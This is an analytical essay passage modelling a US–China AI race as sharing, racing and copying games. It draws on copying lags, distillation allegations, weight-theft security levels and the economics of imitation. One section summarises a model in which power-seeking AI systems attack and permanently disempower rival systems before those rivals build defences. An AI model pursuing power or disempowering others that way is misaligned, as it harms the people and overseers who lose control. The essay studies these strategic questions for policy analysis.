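The argument that a lead may not be worth much has been made without any of this algebra. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the view of those who favour a race. Each actor gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. They first lower the payoff from mutual racing from 2 to 1, because of the dangers of a race. Then they lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because they doubt that it would get far enough ahead to dominate the other. The result is:

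| | B does not race | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A does not race | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Their case for the second change rests partly on theft. They think that state actors can steal models from today's AI companies, and that competitors may always catch up this way if they know how to use and improve what they take. They also question whether a small lead would be decisive even if it lasted. If AI passes through a long series of capability levels, a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 even though no single step gave it that power.

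Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in their revised matrix. It is still weakly dominant, since it does as well as restraint against a rival that holds back (3 against 3) and better against a rival that races (1 against 0). This puts the matrix exactly on the border between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. The sharing game is on the same border when λ is 1/3, because a lone builder then gets 8, the same as a state that shares. In their final matrix, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the payoff from mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, which makes the game a stag hunt. They ask readers to rely only on the order of the payoffs, so their numbers shouldn't be used to calculate how much trust is needed.

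I think their argument supports a bigger change than they make. If a lone racer can't dominate its rival because the rival soon catches up, the rival's payoff should rise as well, but they leave it at 0. They note in a footnote that losing is much less frightening if the winner can't dominate. In the sharing game, theft helps the copier more than it hurts the builder. When λ falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the builder's payoff drops by 1.2 and the copier's rises by 2.8. If the 0 in their final matrix rose above 1, holding back would be dominant and would not require trust.

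In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks what the United States would do if it raced to AGI and got there a year or two before China. Other countries would then know that AGI is possible and could borrow, steal or imitate their way to it. Gwern's candidates include massive hacking of Chinese AI programmes, air strikes, licensing the system to China, and enjoying a year of very fast growth until the Chinese systems arrive. Gwern argues that anyone who wants a race should say which of these they expect a government to carry out.

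In the example, a year's lead is long enough to keep the game well inside the prisoner's dilemma, with a λ of 0.63 and a payoff of 9.8 for a lone builder. Gwern's question makes more sense as a challenge to the value of a. Fast growth mostly comes from having the system, so it belongs in V, which a state also gets if its rival has the system. Only plans that depend on the rival not having the system add to a, and on Gwern's list those are the violent ones. If a were 3 instead of 6, a lone builder with a year's lead would get 7.9, and a state would no longer gain by leaving a joint project.

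Gwern draws a comparison with the United States' monopoly on the atomic bomb. The only plan that might have kept that monopoly was something like John von Neumann's proposal to bomb Moscow immediately, which was never going to happen. This is a good reason to doubt that a government would fully exploit a lead, but a weaker reason to think that a rival would count on its restraint.

*Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that better security against theft makes winning more valuable.

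### If a brief monopoly is enough

The main objection to this argument is that the value of a lead may not grow smoothly with its length. In the formula, a builder that has the system to itself for a tenth of its useful life gets a tenth of a. But if a few weeks are enough to disable the rival's AI programme for good, the builder gets the whole of a, and the copying lag is irrelevant because the rival never gets a copy.

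*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or stop it from being built. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the leader takes almost all the value, and the loser has no equivalent of a nuclear second strike to deter the leader.

How long a lead has to be is easier to see in a model by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who ask whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. Their actors are AI systems that seek power, but the timing works in the same way for states. The leader needs some time to prepare and carry out an attack that would permanently disempower an undefended rival. Call this the attack time, AT. The follower gets its own system after a lag, LT, and then needs a defence time, DT, to protect itself. The leader succeeds if it attacks before the defence is ready:

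AT < LT + DT.

The leader can therefore disarm its rival only if the lag is longer than AT − DT. If an attack takes 60 days and a defence takes 30, the lag has to be more than 30 days. If defence takes longer than attack, the leader wins however short the lag is, even if the follower steals a copy the next day.

With a copying lag of one month, the lone builder gets about 6.5 in the smooth version of the sharing game, and sharing is dominant. If one month is just long enough to disarm the rival, the lone builder gets 12 and the other state gets −4, as in the game without theft. The game then changes directly to the original prisoner's dilemma, with no stag hunt in between.

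Nobody knows the attack and defence times, so in practice the leader's chance of success rises over a range of lags instead of jumping at one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example where the three times are normally distributed, with averages of 30 for attack, 3 for defence and 15 for the lag, and standard deviations of 3, 1 and 3. The leader then has about a 0.3% chance of succeeding. If the units are days and only the average lag changes, the chance is about 8% at 21 days, 50% at 27 days and 92% at 33 days. This rise is still much steeper than any in the smooth model, where twelve more days would raise λ by about 0.03.

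They think it fairly likely that attack will be quicker than defence, at least when neither side has invested much. Their evidence is from cybersecurity, where an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed, while the defender has to find nearly all of them. With enough investment, the advantage may pass to the defender, because the defender eventually runs out of flaws to fix.

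The model probably makes it look too easy for the leader to disarm the follower. In the model, the follower starts building a defence only once it has its own system. A real state can start years earlier, and a nuclear power already has a deterrent that the leader would also have to disable. On the other hand, the leader's system would be better than anything the defenders had when they prepared.

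People who think a short lead is decisive and people who think it is nearly worthless disagree more about where the threshold lies than about whether there is one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example of level 30 against level 15 also has a threshold, but a distant one. If no lead shorter than a year gave the builder any advantage, a lone builder with an eight-month lead would get 6 instead of 9, and mutual sharing would be an equilibrium at lags where the smooth model has a prisoner's dilemma. A threshold can therefore make sharing easier if the copy usually arrives before the threshold is reached, or harder if it usually arrives after.

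### Uncertain disarmament

The possibility that a short lead is decisive can affect a state's choice even if the state isn't confident of it. In the earlier case where λ is 0.1 and sharing is dominant, suppose that a lone builder has a probability p of disarming its rival before the copy arrives. If it fails, suppose for now that nothing else happens and the payoffs are the usual 6.6 and 8.1.

The lone builder expects 12p + 6.6(1 − p), which exceeds the 8 from sharing if p is above about 26%. The state that waits to copy expects −4p + 8.1(1 − p), which is less than the 6 from building if p is above about 17%, assuming that a state with its own programme is safe. Sharing is therefore still dominant below 17%, but the game is a stag hunt between 17% and 26% and a prisoner's dilemma above 26%. The risk of being disarmed can make building the better choice at a lower probability than the prospect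 of disarming the other state can.

However, an attacker would be unlikely to end up with 6.6 after a failed attack on a nuclear power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein account for this in a later version of their model, where an actor attacks only if it is confident enough of success, given how bad failure would be. If the builder loses 10 when an attack fails, it would attack only if its chance of success were above about 65%, and leaving the joint project to attack would be worthwhile only above about 74%. A rival that knew this would have no reason to fear an attack if the builder's chance of success were 20% or 30%, but it would have to be sure that the builder's own estimate was that low.

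## How fast AI systems are copied in practice

Nobody has measured the copying lag directly. The usual substitute is the time that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, take to match the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese and most of the leading closed ones are American, so this gap is also a rough guide to how far China is behind. Recent estimates mostly fall between four and seven months. That range includes the border between the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, which is at 4.9 months in the example, so the way the gap is measured can affect which game applies.

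### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index of capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that model. On average, that date was four months earlier.

The length of the gap depends on how "significantly" is defined. Epoch AI re-estimated the scores many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the re-estimates. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the gap is six months. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

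Epoch AI also says its estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and leading developers don't always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though its data are patchy.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, the only kind it measured (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from February. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from November 2025. AISI treats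 the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, so it seems to have narrowed.

However, the comparison ends just before April 2026, when two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the biggest improvements AISI had seen. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match them. Kimi K3, a later model from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models in a joint test by AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI reached a similar verdict on GLM-5.2. By October, the gap on Epoch AI's cyber index was six to seven months, according to its *Open-weight models*.

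The system in the game is clearly more capable than anything before it, so the time a follower needs to catch up after a jump in capability is probably a better guide than the average over many small releases. That favours the longer estimates.

Estimated lags for Chinese models as a group are also relatively long. Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, puts the average at about seven months since 2023, while Epoch AI's average for open-weight models over nearly the same period was three months. Part of the difference may be due to American companies, which also released strong open-weight models in those years. The two averages may also use different definitions of catching up.

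### Why the gap is not a theft delay

All these figures measure how long followers took to catch up by any means. A Chinese developer that matches an American model's test scores after four months may have read published papers, worked out the same ideas independently, trained on the American model's outputs, or done some of each, and the scores would not show which.

The gap sets a rough upper limit on L, since a rival that can catch up by other means won't wait longer than that for a stolen copy. But L could be much shorter. A state that stole a weights file could have a working copy as soon as it had set up the chips to run it, and if it kept the copy secret, the copy wouldn't appear in any public test results.

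For a government project, though, even the ceiling could be higher than the scores suggest. The lag is measured from a model's public release, but the developer has the model as soon as training ends. The followers also had whatever help distillation gave them. If a government kept its system private and sold no access, a rival that couldn't steal the weights would probably need longer than four to seven months.

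### The distillation allegations

Most of the public evidence of copying concerns distillation, and nearly all of it comes from companies that say they are the victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, generated more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a letter to a US House committee on 12 February, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Google also complained of distillation that month, Lawfare reports. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot too, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

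The largest numbers concern Alibaba. In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with the company had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic's September figures, as reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), are higher still:

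| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

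The daily averages are simple division. They may exaggerate the shorter campaigns, since Anthropic could have caught those companies at their busiest.

The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's claims, according to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026). Alibaba did not answer a request from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the newspaper that the accusations were an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The Chinese government has responded more forcefully. Its Ministry of Commerce called the American agencies' claims "groundless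 and legally unsound", EconoTimes reports, and China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

Outsiders can't check the counts, and the companies that publish them have an interest in the result. Anthropic, for example, presents them as a reason to keep restricting chip exports to China, as Liu reports. Even if every number is right, a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much the copier's model improved. Most of the copying also seems to have been from Anthropic's less capable models. In the period covered by Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), only one distillation case involved its most capable models, those in the Fable or Mythos class.

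In October, Anthropic said that its new safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to collect, according to EconoTimes. This may allow a better test of how much distillation helps Chinese developers keep up. If it helps a lot, and other American companies achieve similar reductions, the gap should widen over the following months. If the gap stays where it is, published work and independent reinvention probably matter more.

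Collecting a system's outputs is cheap compared with building one. AISI's tests on Claude Opus 4.5 cost roughly $85 per 100 million tokens. If each of Alibaba's 151 million alleged exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, and each token cost a hundred times as much as in AISI's tests, the exchanges would have cost about $13 million in total. That is a little over a thousandth of what Anthropic spent on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The copier still has to train a model on the outputs. DeepSeek said it spent about $5.6 million training the model that made it famous, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4, according to Music Business Worldwide. But DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training run, which is usually a small part of the cost of developing a system.

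### Theft of secrets and weights

The best-documented theft was by Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who began copying confidential files in 2022 while building ties with technology companies in China. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He took methods and designs, which are worth little without the factories, chips and engineers to use them. Nearly two years passed between the first copying and the charges, so a builder may think its secret is safe after it has been stolen.

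Neither this case nor the distillation allegations involve a stolen weights file. This is only weak evidence that states haven't stolen one, since a state that had would want to keep the theft secret.

Another approach is to ask whether developers could stop such a theft if a state attempted it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) set out five security levels, each meant to be likely to stop a particular kind of attacker:

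| Level | Attacker | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Individual professionals looking for easy targets | up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | up to $1 billion |

The later Financial Times report put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. If that is correct, the two companies can probably stop a criminal gang but not a routine operation by a capable state.

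RAND's budgets also give a rough idea of k, the cost of theft. Suppose a system costs $10 billion to develop, a little less than a year of Anthropic's research computing at its early 2026 rate. The example sets c at 4, so a $10 million operation would cost 0.004 and a $1 billion operation 0.4. The example's k of 0.5 is therefore higher than the cost of even the most expensive operation on RAND's scale. The budgets leave out the agencies and networks a state has built up over decades, but a state would pay for most of those anyway.

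*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 games run over four years, in which players often stole from each other. This is weak evidence about real governments, because the findings come from the recollections of the people who ran the games, not from a controlled experiment, and the games' designers decided how easy stealing would be. Players who are caught also don't face sanctions, lose an embassy or go to prison. The games do suggest, unsurprisingly, that people who think through a race for a few hours soon see theft as an obvious option.

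### What a thief still lacks

A stolen system needs chips to run on. The United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China has 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that Just Security cites. This ratio of about five to one is far below the sixteen to one in the estimate given earlier, so the size of the American advantage is uncertain. Distillation needs chips too. Liu reports that Anthropic argues copying its models at scale is impossible without advanced chips.

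A chip shortage lowers the value of a system that a state builds as well as one that it steals, so it doesn't necessarily make theft less attractive. Suppose the shortage halves V for the state that is behind, from 10 to 5. If its rival is building, that state then does better by copying than by building at any lag up to about 5.9 months, compared with 3.5 months without the shortage. The state with more chips keeps some of its advantage after its rival gets the copy, so building alone is worth more to it than λ implies.

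The thief also lacks most of the know-how needed to build the next version. A state that had stolen GPT-5 on its release in August 2025 would have had one of the best models in the world. By the time GPT-5.5 came out the following April, the stolen model would have been about 8 points behind on Epoch AI's index, the same as the average gap for open-weight models in early 2026. A state that relies on theft therefore has to keep stealing, and each theft gives the builder another chance to notice and improve its security.

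Distillation leaves a different gap, because the copier can train only on the outputs it can get from the original model. The Decoder suggests this may be why Kimi K3 was so far behind on cyber tasks. This is plausible, because a developer that blocks dangerous cyber requests gives the copier few examples to learn from.

### Four and seven months in the example

If the measured gaps are used as the copying lag in spite of all this, the two ends of the range lead to different games. With ρ at 1, a lag of four months gives a λ of 0.28, which is in the stag hunt, and a lag of seven months gives 0.44, which is in the prisoner's dilemma. The result depends just as much on how fast systems go out of date:

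| ρ | Lag | λ | Lone builder | Copier | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 months | 0.15 | 6.9 | 7.4 | Sharing dominant |
| 0.5 | 7 months | 0.25 | 7.5 | 6.0 | Stag hunt |
| 1 | 4 months | 0.28 | 7.7 | 5.5 | Stag hunt |
| 1 | 7 months | 0.44 | 8.7 | 3.3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 4 months | 0.49 | 8.9 | 2.7 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 7 months | 0.69 | 10.1 | −0.1 | Prisoner's dilemma |

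When ρ doubles from 1 to 2, the prisoner's dilemma begins at a lag of about 2.4 months instead of 4.9, and both lags are well above that threshold. When ρ is 0.5, neither lag produces a prisoner's dilemma, although seven months is only just long enough for a stag hunt. When ρ is 1 and the lag is four months, the game is a stag hunt, and a state should share only if it thinks its rival is more than about 61% likely to share.

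Nobody has measured ρ either. A value of 1 means a system loses half its usefulness in a little over eight months, and a value of 2 means about four months. OpenAI's releases suggest the higher value, since Epoch AI's data lists five numbered successors to GPT-5 within nine months of its release. But each was a much smaller advance than the system in the game, and armies and ministries often keep using software long after something better is available.

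Faster progress also doesn't lead to a prisoner's dilemma if the followers speed up in proportion. The gap between leaders and followers on AISI's cyber tasks shrank from 2025 to mid-2026, even though the leading models were improving rapidly.

If the lag is four months, a state's best response to a rival that is building also depends on the cost of theft, k. With k at 0.5, four months is about two weeks longer than the minimum lag at which building is the best response. If stealing costs only 0.004, as in a $10 million operation against a $10 billion system, that minimum rises to just over four months, and the state would do slightly better by copying its rival's system than by building its own.

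## When theft is almost free: who pays for development

In the cases so far, a state that offered to share the cost faced a rival that either agreed or built alone. The rival can also wait and copy the other state's system, which is most attractive when theft is quick and cheap.

### Refusing to pay

If a state offers to share and its partner refuses to pay, assume for now that it builds the system alone. The other state then copies a lone builder, as before, and gets 9.5 − 14λ. Suppose λ is 0.05, which is a lag of about 19 days when ρ is 1. The builder gets 6.3 and the copier gets 8.8:

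| | State 2 shares | State 2 builds alone | State 2 waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 shares | 8, 8 | 8.8, 6.3 | 6.3, 8.8 |
| State 1 builds alone | 6.3, 8.8 | 6, 6 | 6.3, 8.8 |
| State 1 waits | 8.8, 6.3 | 8.8, 6.3 | 0, 0 |

Offering to share is at least as good as building alone whatever the rival does, so neither state has a reason to escalate. But if State 2 is willing to share, State 1 gets a payoff of 8.8 by waiting and 8 by sharing. In each pure equilibrium, one state waits and the other pays for the whole system.

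Waiting is better than sharing with a willing partner when (1 − λ)V − λb − k is greater than V − c/2, which simplifies to

λ(V + b) + k < c/2.

The left side is what the copier loses through the delay and the cost of theft, and the right side is the contribution it avoids. In the example, the condition holds when λ is below about 0.107, a lag of 1.4 months, and a state then has no reason to pay for development. At lags between 1.4 and 3.5 months, theft is still quick enough to remove the reason to escalate, and a state can't do better than sharing, whatever its rival does.

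If stealing costs only 0.004, as in the $10 million operation against a $10 billion system, refusing to pay is worthwhile at lags of up to about 1.8 months. A larger b lowers that limit, to about three weeks when b is 14, because a state that badly fears being without the system won't go without it for long to save money. This fear made a stag hunt harder to resolve, but here it makes states more willing to pay for development.

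An unequal split of the cost might make both states willing to join the project. When λ is 0.05, copying leaves a state 1.2 worse off than getting the system for free at the start, so it will contribute up to 1.2 to a joint project. Its partner could pay the remaining 2.8 and get 7.2, more than the 6.3 it would get by building alone. However, each state would want to be the one that pays 1.2, and as theft gets quicker and cheaper, the most a state will contribute falls to zero.

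### If both states wait

In the extreme case, theft is instant and free, so λ and k are both zero. With only building and waiting available, the game is chicken:

| | State 2 builds | State 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 builds | 6, 6 | 6, 10 |
| State 1 waits | 10, 6 | 0, 0 |

In two equilibria, one state builds and gets 6 while the other copies and gets 10. Their payoffs add up to 16, the same as under sharing, because the states pay only one development cost either way. This free-riding is unfair to the builder but wastes nothing, and the waste comes instead from the states not knowing which of them will build.

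In the mixed equilibrium, each state builds with probability p. Building and waiting have the same expected payoff, so V − c = pV, which gives p = 1 − c/V, or 0.6. Both states build 36% of the time, and neither builds 16% of the time. Each state's expected payoff is 6, compared with 8 if they share the cost. Their combined loss is therefore 4, of which 2.56 comes from the times when neither builds and 1.44 from the times when both pay for the same system.

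Offering to share makes this loss much smaller, even if the rival may refuse. If each state chooses between offering to share and waiting, and builds alone when its offer fails, each offers with probability 0.75 and has an expected payoff of 7.5. There is only a 1 in 16 chance that both wait and neither develops the system.

If both states wait, either can also decide to build later. Economists call this a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping that the other will give in first, here by building. Suppose delay reduces the value of every outcome at a rate r per year. A state that holds out loses r(V − c) per year of delay, but gains c if the rival gives in. The expected loss and gain balance if the rival gives in at a yearly rate of r(V − c)/c. If r is 20%, that rate is 0.3 for each state, and the first one builds after 20 months on average. Each state again expects only 6,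 the same as it would get by building at once.

### Paying only if the other pays

State 1 could try to solve this by announcing that it will pay half if State 2 pays half, and nothing otherwise. If State 2 believed this, it would pay 2 and get 8, because refusing would leave it without a system.

But suppose State 2 refuses anyway. State 1 can now carry out its threat and get 0, or build alone and get 6, even though State 2 will steal the result. State 1 does better by building, so its threat is not credible, meaning that it would not want to carry out the threat when the time came. This is true whenever V exceeds c or, with a copying lag, whenever V + λa exceeds c.

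State 1 might make a milder threat, such as a delay. With r still at 20%, State 2 would rather pay its half now than wait about 13 months or more to copy for free. But carrying out even this threat would cut State 1's payoff from 6 to 4.8, so State 1 would be tempted to relent as soon as State 2 refused.

The threat would work if State 1 could give up its freedom to build alone, for example through a law that let it spend money only on a joint project. A legislature that passed this law could repeal it, though, and would have good reason to do so once the rival had refused. (A state that expects many more such negotiations may carry out a costly threat for the sake of its reputation.)

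State 2 can also try to commit itself by giving up its ability to build. Without a development programme, it can't be persuaded to develop the system, so its rival must either pay for development or go without. A chip shortage could have a similar effect without any planning. This suggests that the United States, which has much more computing capacity, would be more likely to end up as the builder and China as the copier. But China is still spending heavily on its own systems, so it apparently doesn't expect theft to be quick and reliable enough to replace them.

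### A system that neither would build alone

Now suppose the system costs 12, while having it is still worth 10 to each state. If theft is instant and free, a lone builder gets −2, so neither state builds alone. The threat to walk away is now credible because walking away is what each state would prefer to do. Sharing costs each state 6 and leaves it with 4:

| | State 2 pays half | State 2 refuses |
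|---|---|---|
| State 1 pays half | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| State 1 refuses | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Joint funding is an equilibrium, since a state that refuses loses 4. If both states refuse, nothing is developed, and this is also an equilibrium because neither can start the project alone. But whatever the other state does, offering to pay is at least as good as refusing, so the states should be able to reach joint funding, the better outcome.

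This relies on the project returning a state's money if the other doesn't pay. If State 1 had to spend its 6 first, with no refund, its payoff would be −6 if State 2 refused. Sharing would then be worthwhile only if State 1 thought State 2 was more than 60% likely to pay. Two governments that distrust each other would benefit from putting their contributions in escrow or paying in small instalments.

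When theft is instant and free, a joint project is worth paying for if it costs up to 20, but a lone project only if it costs up to 10. A cost between 10 and 20 can therefore make an agreement easier to reach, because neither state can count on the other to pay for everything.

A longer lag can make building alone worthwhile again. With c at 12 and k at 0.5, this happens when λ is above 1/3, because the builder then has the system to itself for long enough. Refusing to pay is still better than sharing the cost until λ reaches about 0.39. At lags between 4.9 and 6 months, then, each state again has a reason to let its rival pay for development.

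It is hard to say whether any AI system would cost a great power more than it was worth. A government that believed its security depended on the system would probably set V far above the development cost, so free-riding would remain the problem.

### Races and waiting games among firms

Economists have studied both racing and waiting among firms that can copy each other. Dasgupta (1988) names both in the title of *Patents, Priority and Imitation or, the Economics of Races and Waiting Games*. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2019) show how the cost of imitation can move firms between racing and waiting in *Dynamic competition and intellectual property rights in a model of product development*.

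In their model, two identical firms decide when to bring out a new product in a market whose size changes unpredictably. The first to invest pays the cost of innovation and earns monopoly profits until the other pays the cost of imitation and enters. Above a critical imitation cost, the firms race for those monopoly profits. Below it, each would rather go second. If imitation is very cheap, the second firm enters immediately after the first, and both delay because each is waiting for the other to introduce the product.

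The firms waste the advantage of their preferred position by investing too early in a race and too late in a waiting game. Their combined value is highest at the critical cost, where neither position is worth competing for. The two states lose in a similar way, because in the mixed equilibrium each expects only the payoff it would get by building immediately.

Billette de Villemeur and colleagues also find that waiting is more likely in markets that grow fast and fluctuate a lot, because a firm that delays keeps its options open. AI fits that description quite well. But a firm that delays loses only profits, while a state may also worry about what its rival could do with the system in the meantime. That worry, b in the sharing game, makes states less inclined to wait than firms.

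A government can also change the incentives of firms, though not of rival states, by strengthening patents. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues conclude that patent protection should raise the cost of imitation to at least a certain level. They cite a study of many countries by Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman, which finds that stronger patents bring new drugs to market much sooner.

Delay can occur even when only one firm can innovate. In Mukherjee and Pennings (2003), *Imitation, patent protection and welfare*, a firm that has already invented a technology has a reason to put off adopting it when cheap imitation is a credible threat. A state might similarly finish a system but delay using it if use made theft easier, which would reduce the value of building.

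### Joint research when results leak

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, ask whether two firms would do more research if they decided on it together. Research lowers a firm's production costs, and a fraction β of the benefit leaks to its rival for free. The firms first choose how much research to do and then compete in the market.

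Let m be the gap between the highest price anyone would pay for the product and the unit cost of making it without research. Let G be a number that rises with the cost of research. If each firm decides for itself, it does this much research:

m(2 − β) / [G − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

If they choose research levels to maximise their combined profit, each does

m(1 + β) / [G − (1 + β)²].

With G set at 9 for illustration, the amounts are:

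| β | Each firm decides for itself | The firms decide together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29m | 0.13m |
| 0.5 | 0.22m | 0.22m |
| 1 | 0.14m | 0.40m |

The two columns cross at a β of 0.5 for every value of G. When little leaks, a firm's research mainly lets it take sales from its rival, and firms that decide together take this harm into account and do less research. When more than half leaks, research helps the rival on balance. A firm that decides for itself ignores this benefit and does too little research, so cooperation raises both research and output.

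The sharing game has the same two problems, duplication when copying lags are long and free-riding when they are very short. But the cooperating firms still run separate laboratories and pay for their own research, while the two states can save half the development cost by running only one project.

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin say that the higher profits from cooperating can be enough to make firms do so without a subsidy. This explains why they would sign an agreement, but not why they would keep it. When β is above one half, a firm can increase its own profit by quietly doing less research than it promised while its partner keeps to the deal. Firms, unlike rival states, can at least sign enforceable contracts against this.

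In a correction published under the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) note that β tends to be higher for general research than for work on a specific application, and that partners in an agreement learn more from each other than outsiders do. In a fully integrated laboratory, β could reach 1. A joint AI project would therefore give both states the general methods, which a thief of the weights alone would mostly miss. The example leaves out this reason to pay. If what its researchers learned made joining worth at least 1.5 more to each state, refusing would no longer be worthwhile, even with instant theft at the example's cost of 0.5.

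### When countries steal from each other

Spying can be very cheap. *Eavesdropping and Innovation* (Chen, Jungbauer and Lemus, 2022) describes a case in which Four Pillars paid a senior research engineer at its competitor Avery Dennison $160,000 over eight years for research documents and secret adhesive formulas. The paper models innovation in two stages, where patents can't protect the initial breakthrough, so a firm has to keep it secret. Much the same is true of the methods behind an AI system.

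Whitney and Gaisford (1999), in *An Inquiry Into the Rationale for Economic Espionage*, study spying between countries whose firms compete. Spying saves a country's firms money and can give them a strategic advantage over foreign rivals. They find that the spying country typically gains even though its target will often conduct counter-espionage. Two producing countries that spy on each other may both be better off, because each gets technology from the other.

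In the sharing game, neither state gains from mutual theft, because both build the same system. But suppose the system has two parts, each costing 2, and works only with both. If each state builds a different part and instantly copies the other's, each gets 8, as in a joint project. Neither state gains by dropping its part while its rival builds only the other, because it would then have no working system.

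The two states would have reached the same result as sharing the cost, without signing an agreement. However, if State 2 refuses at the start to build its part, State 1 will build both parts and get 6 rather than go without, which is the same weakness as before. Dividing the work also requires each state to know what the other is doing and to trust a part it didn't make.

In *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*, Bessen and Maskin (2009) argue that imitation can raise an inventing firm's own expected profit if each invention builds on earlier ones and different innovators follow different lines of research. A state that lets its rival copy today's system might likewise benefit from the rival's later improvements, but only if it could copy them in turn and valued them more than it feared the rival's progress.

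The evidence from American firms is less encouraging for builders. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2026) compiled 164 publicly disclosed incidents and found that China benefited from 80% of them. In the five years after a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending each fell by about 40%. Failed attempts had no such effect, so spies were probably not just choosing companies about to decline.

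*U.S.-China Innovation Competition*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, finds that after Chinese access to information about American firms increases, those firms spend less on research and Chinese firms patent more in the same areas. The information came from sources such as company filings, not theft, but theft may have similar effects.

Both results are consistent with copying making firms less willing to invest. But a firm may also cut research after a theft because it has less revenue, and that is a weaker reason for a government to cut spending on a system it considers vital. Kao and Tadepalli also find the largest revenue losses in industries that spend relatively little on research, where the stolen technology is well established. AI companies spend a great deal on research and replace their systems quickly, so a single theft might hurt them less.

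Espionage may also destroy value as well as move it between countries. Kao and Tadepalli estimate that American exports in the affected sectors fell by 40% over ten years and world exports by 10%, and they find no evidence that China gained a larger share of the world market. They are less sure of these estimates than of their results for individual firms. In the sharing game, a thief with an instant copy gets the full 10, which may be too high.

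### Giving the system away

If a rival will soon steal the system anyway, the builder might consider publishing it. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a race in which each developer chooses whether to open its system to everyone. Opening it brings improvements from outside contributors and can help with recruitment, but it also lets rivals use the system. Each developer cares about its progress relative to its best rival's, so it opens its system only if doing so improves its own position at least as much as the best rival's.

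Developers that are far behind usually have the most to gain from opening their systems. Suppose that three developers are at 10, 8 and 4 on a scale of progress. If the last one opens its system, it might gain 1, while the leader gains only 0.5 and the middle developer gains 2. The last developer is then at 5 and the leader at 10.5, so the gap between them has shrunk from 6 to 5.5. If the leader opened its system instead and gained 1 while the middle developer gained 2, its lead would shrink from 2 to 1.

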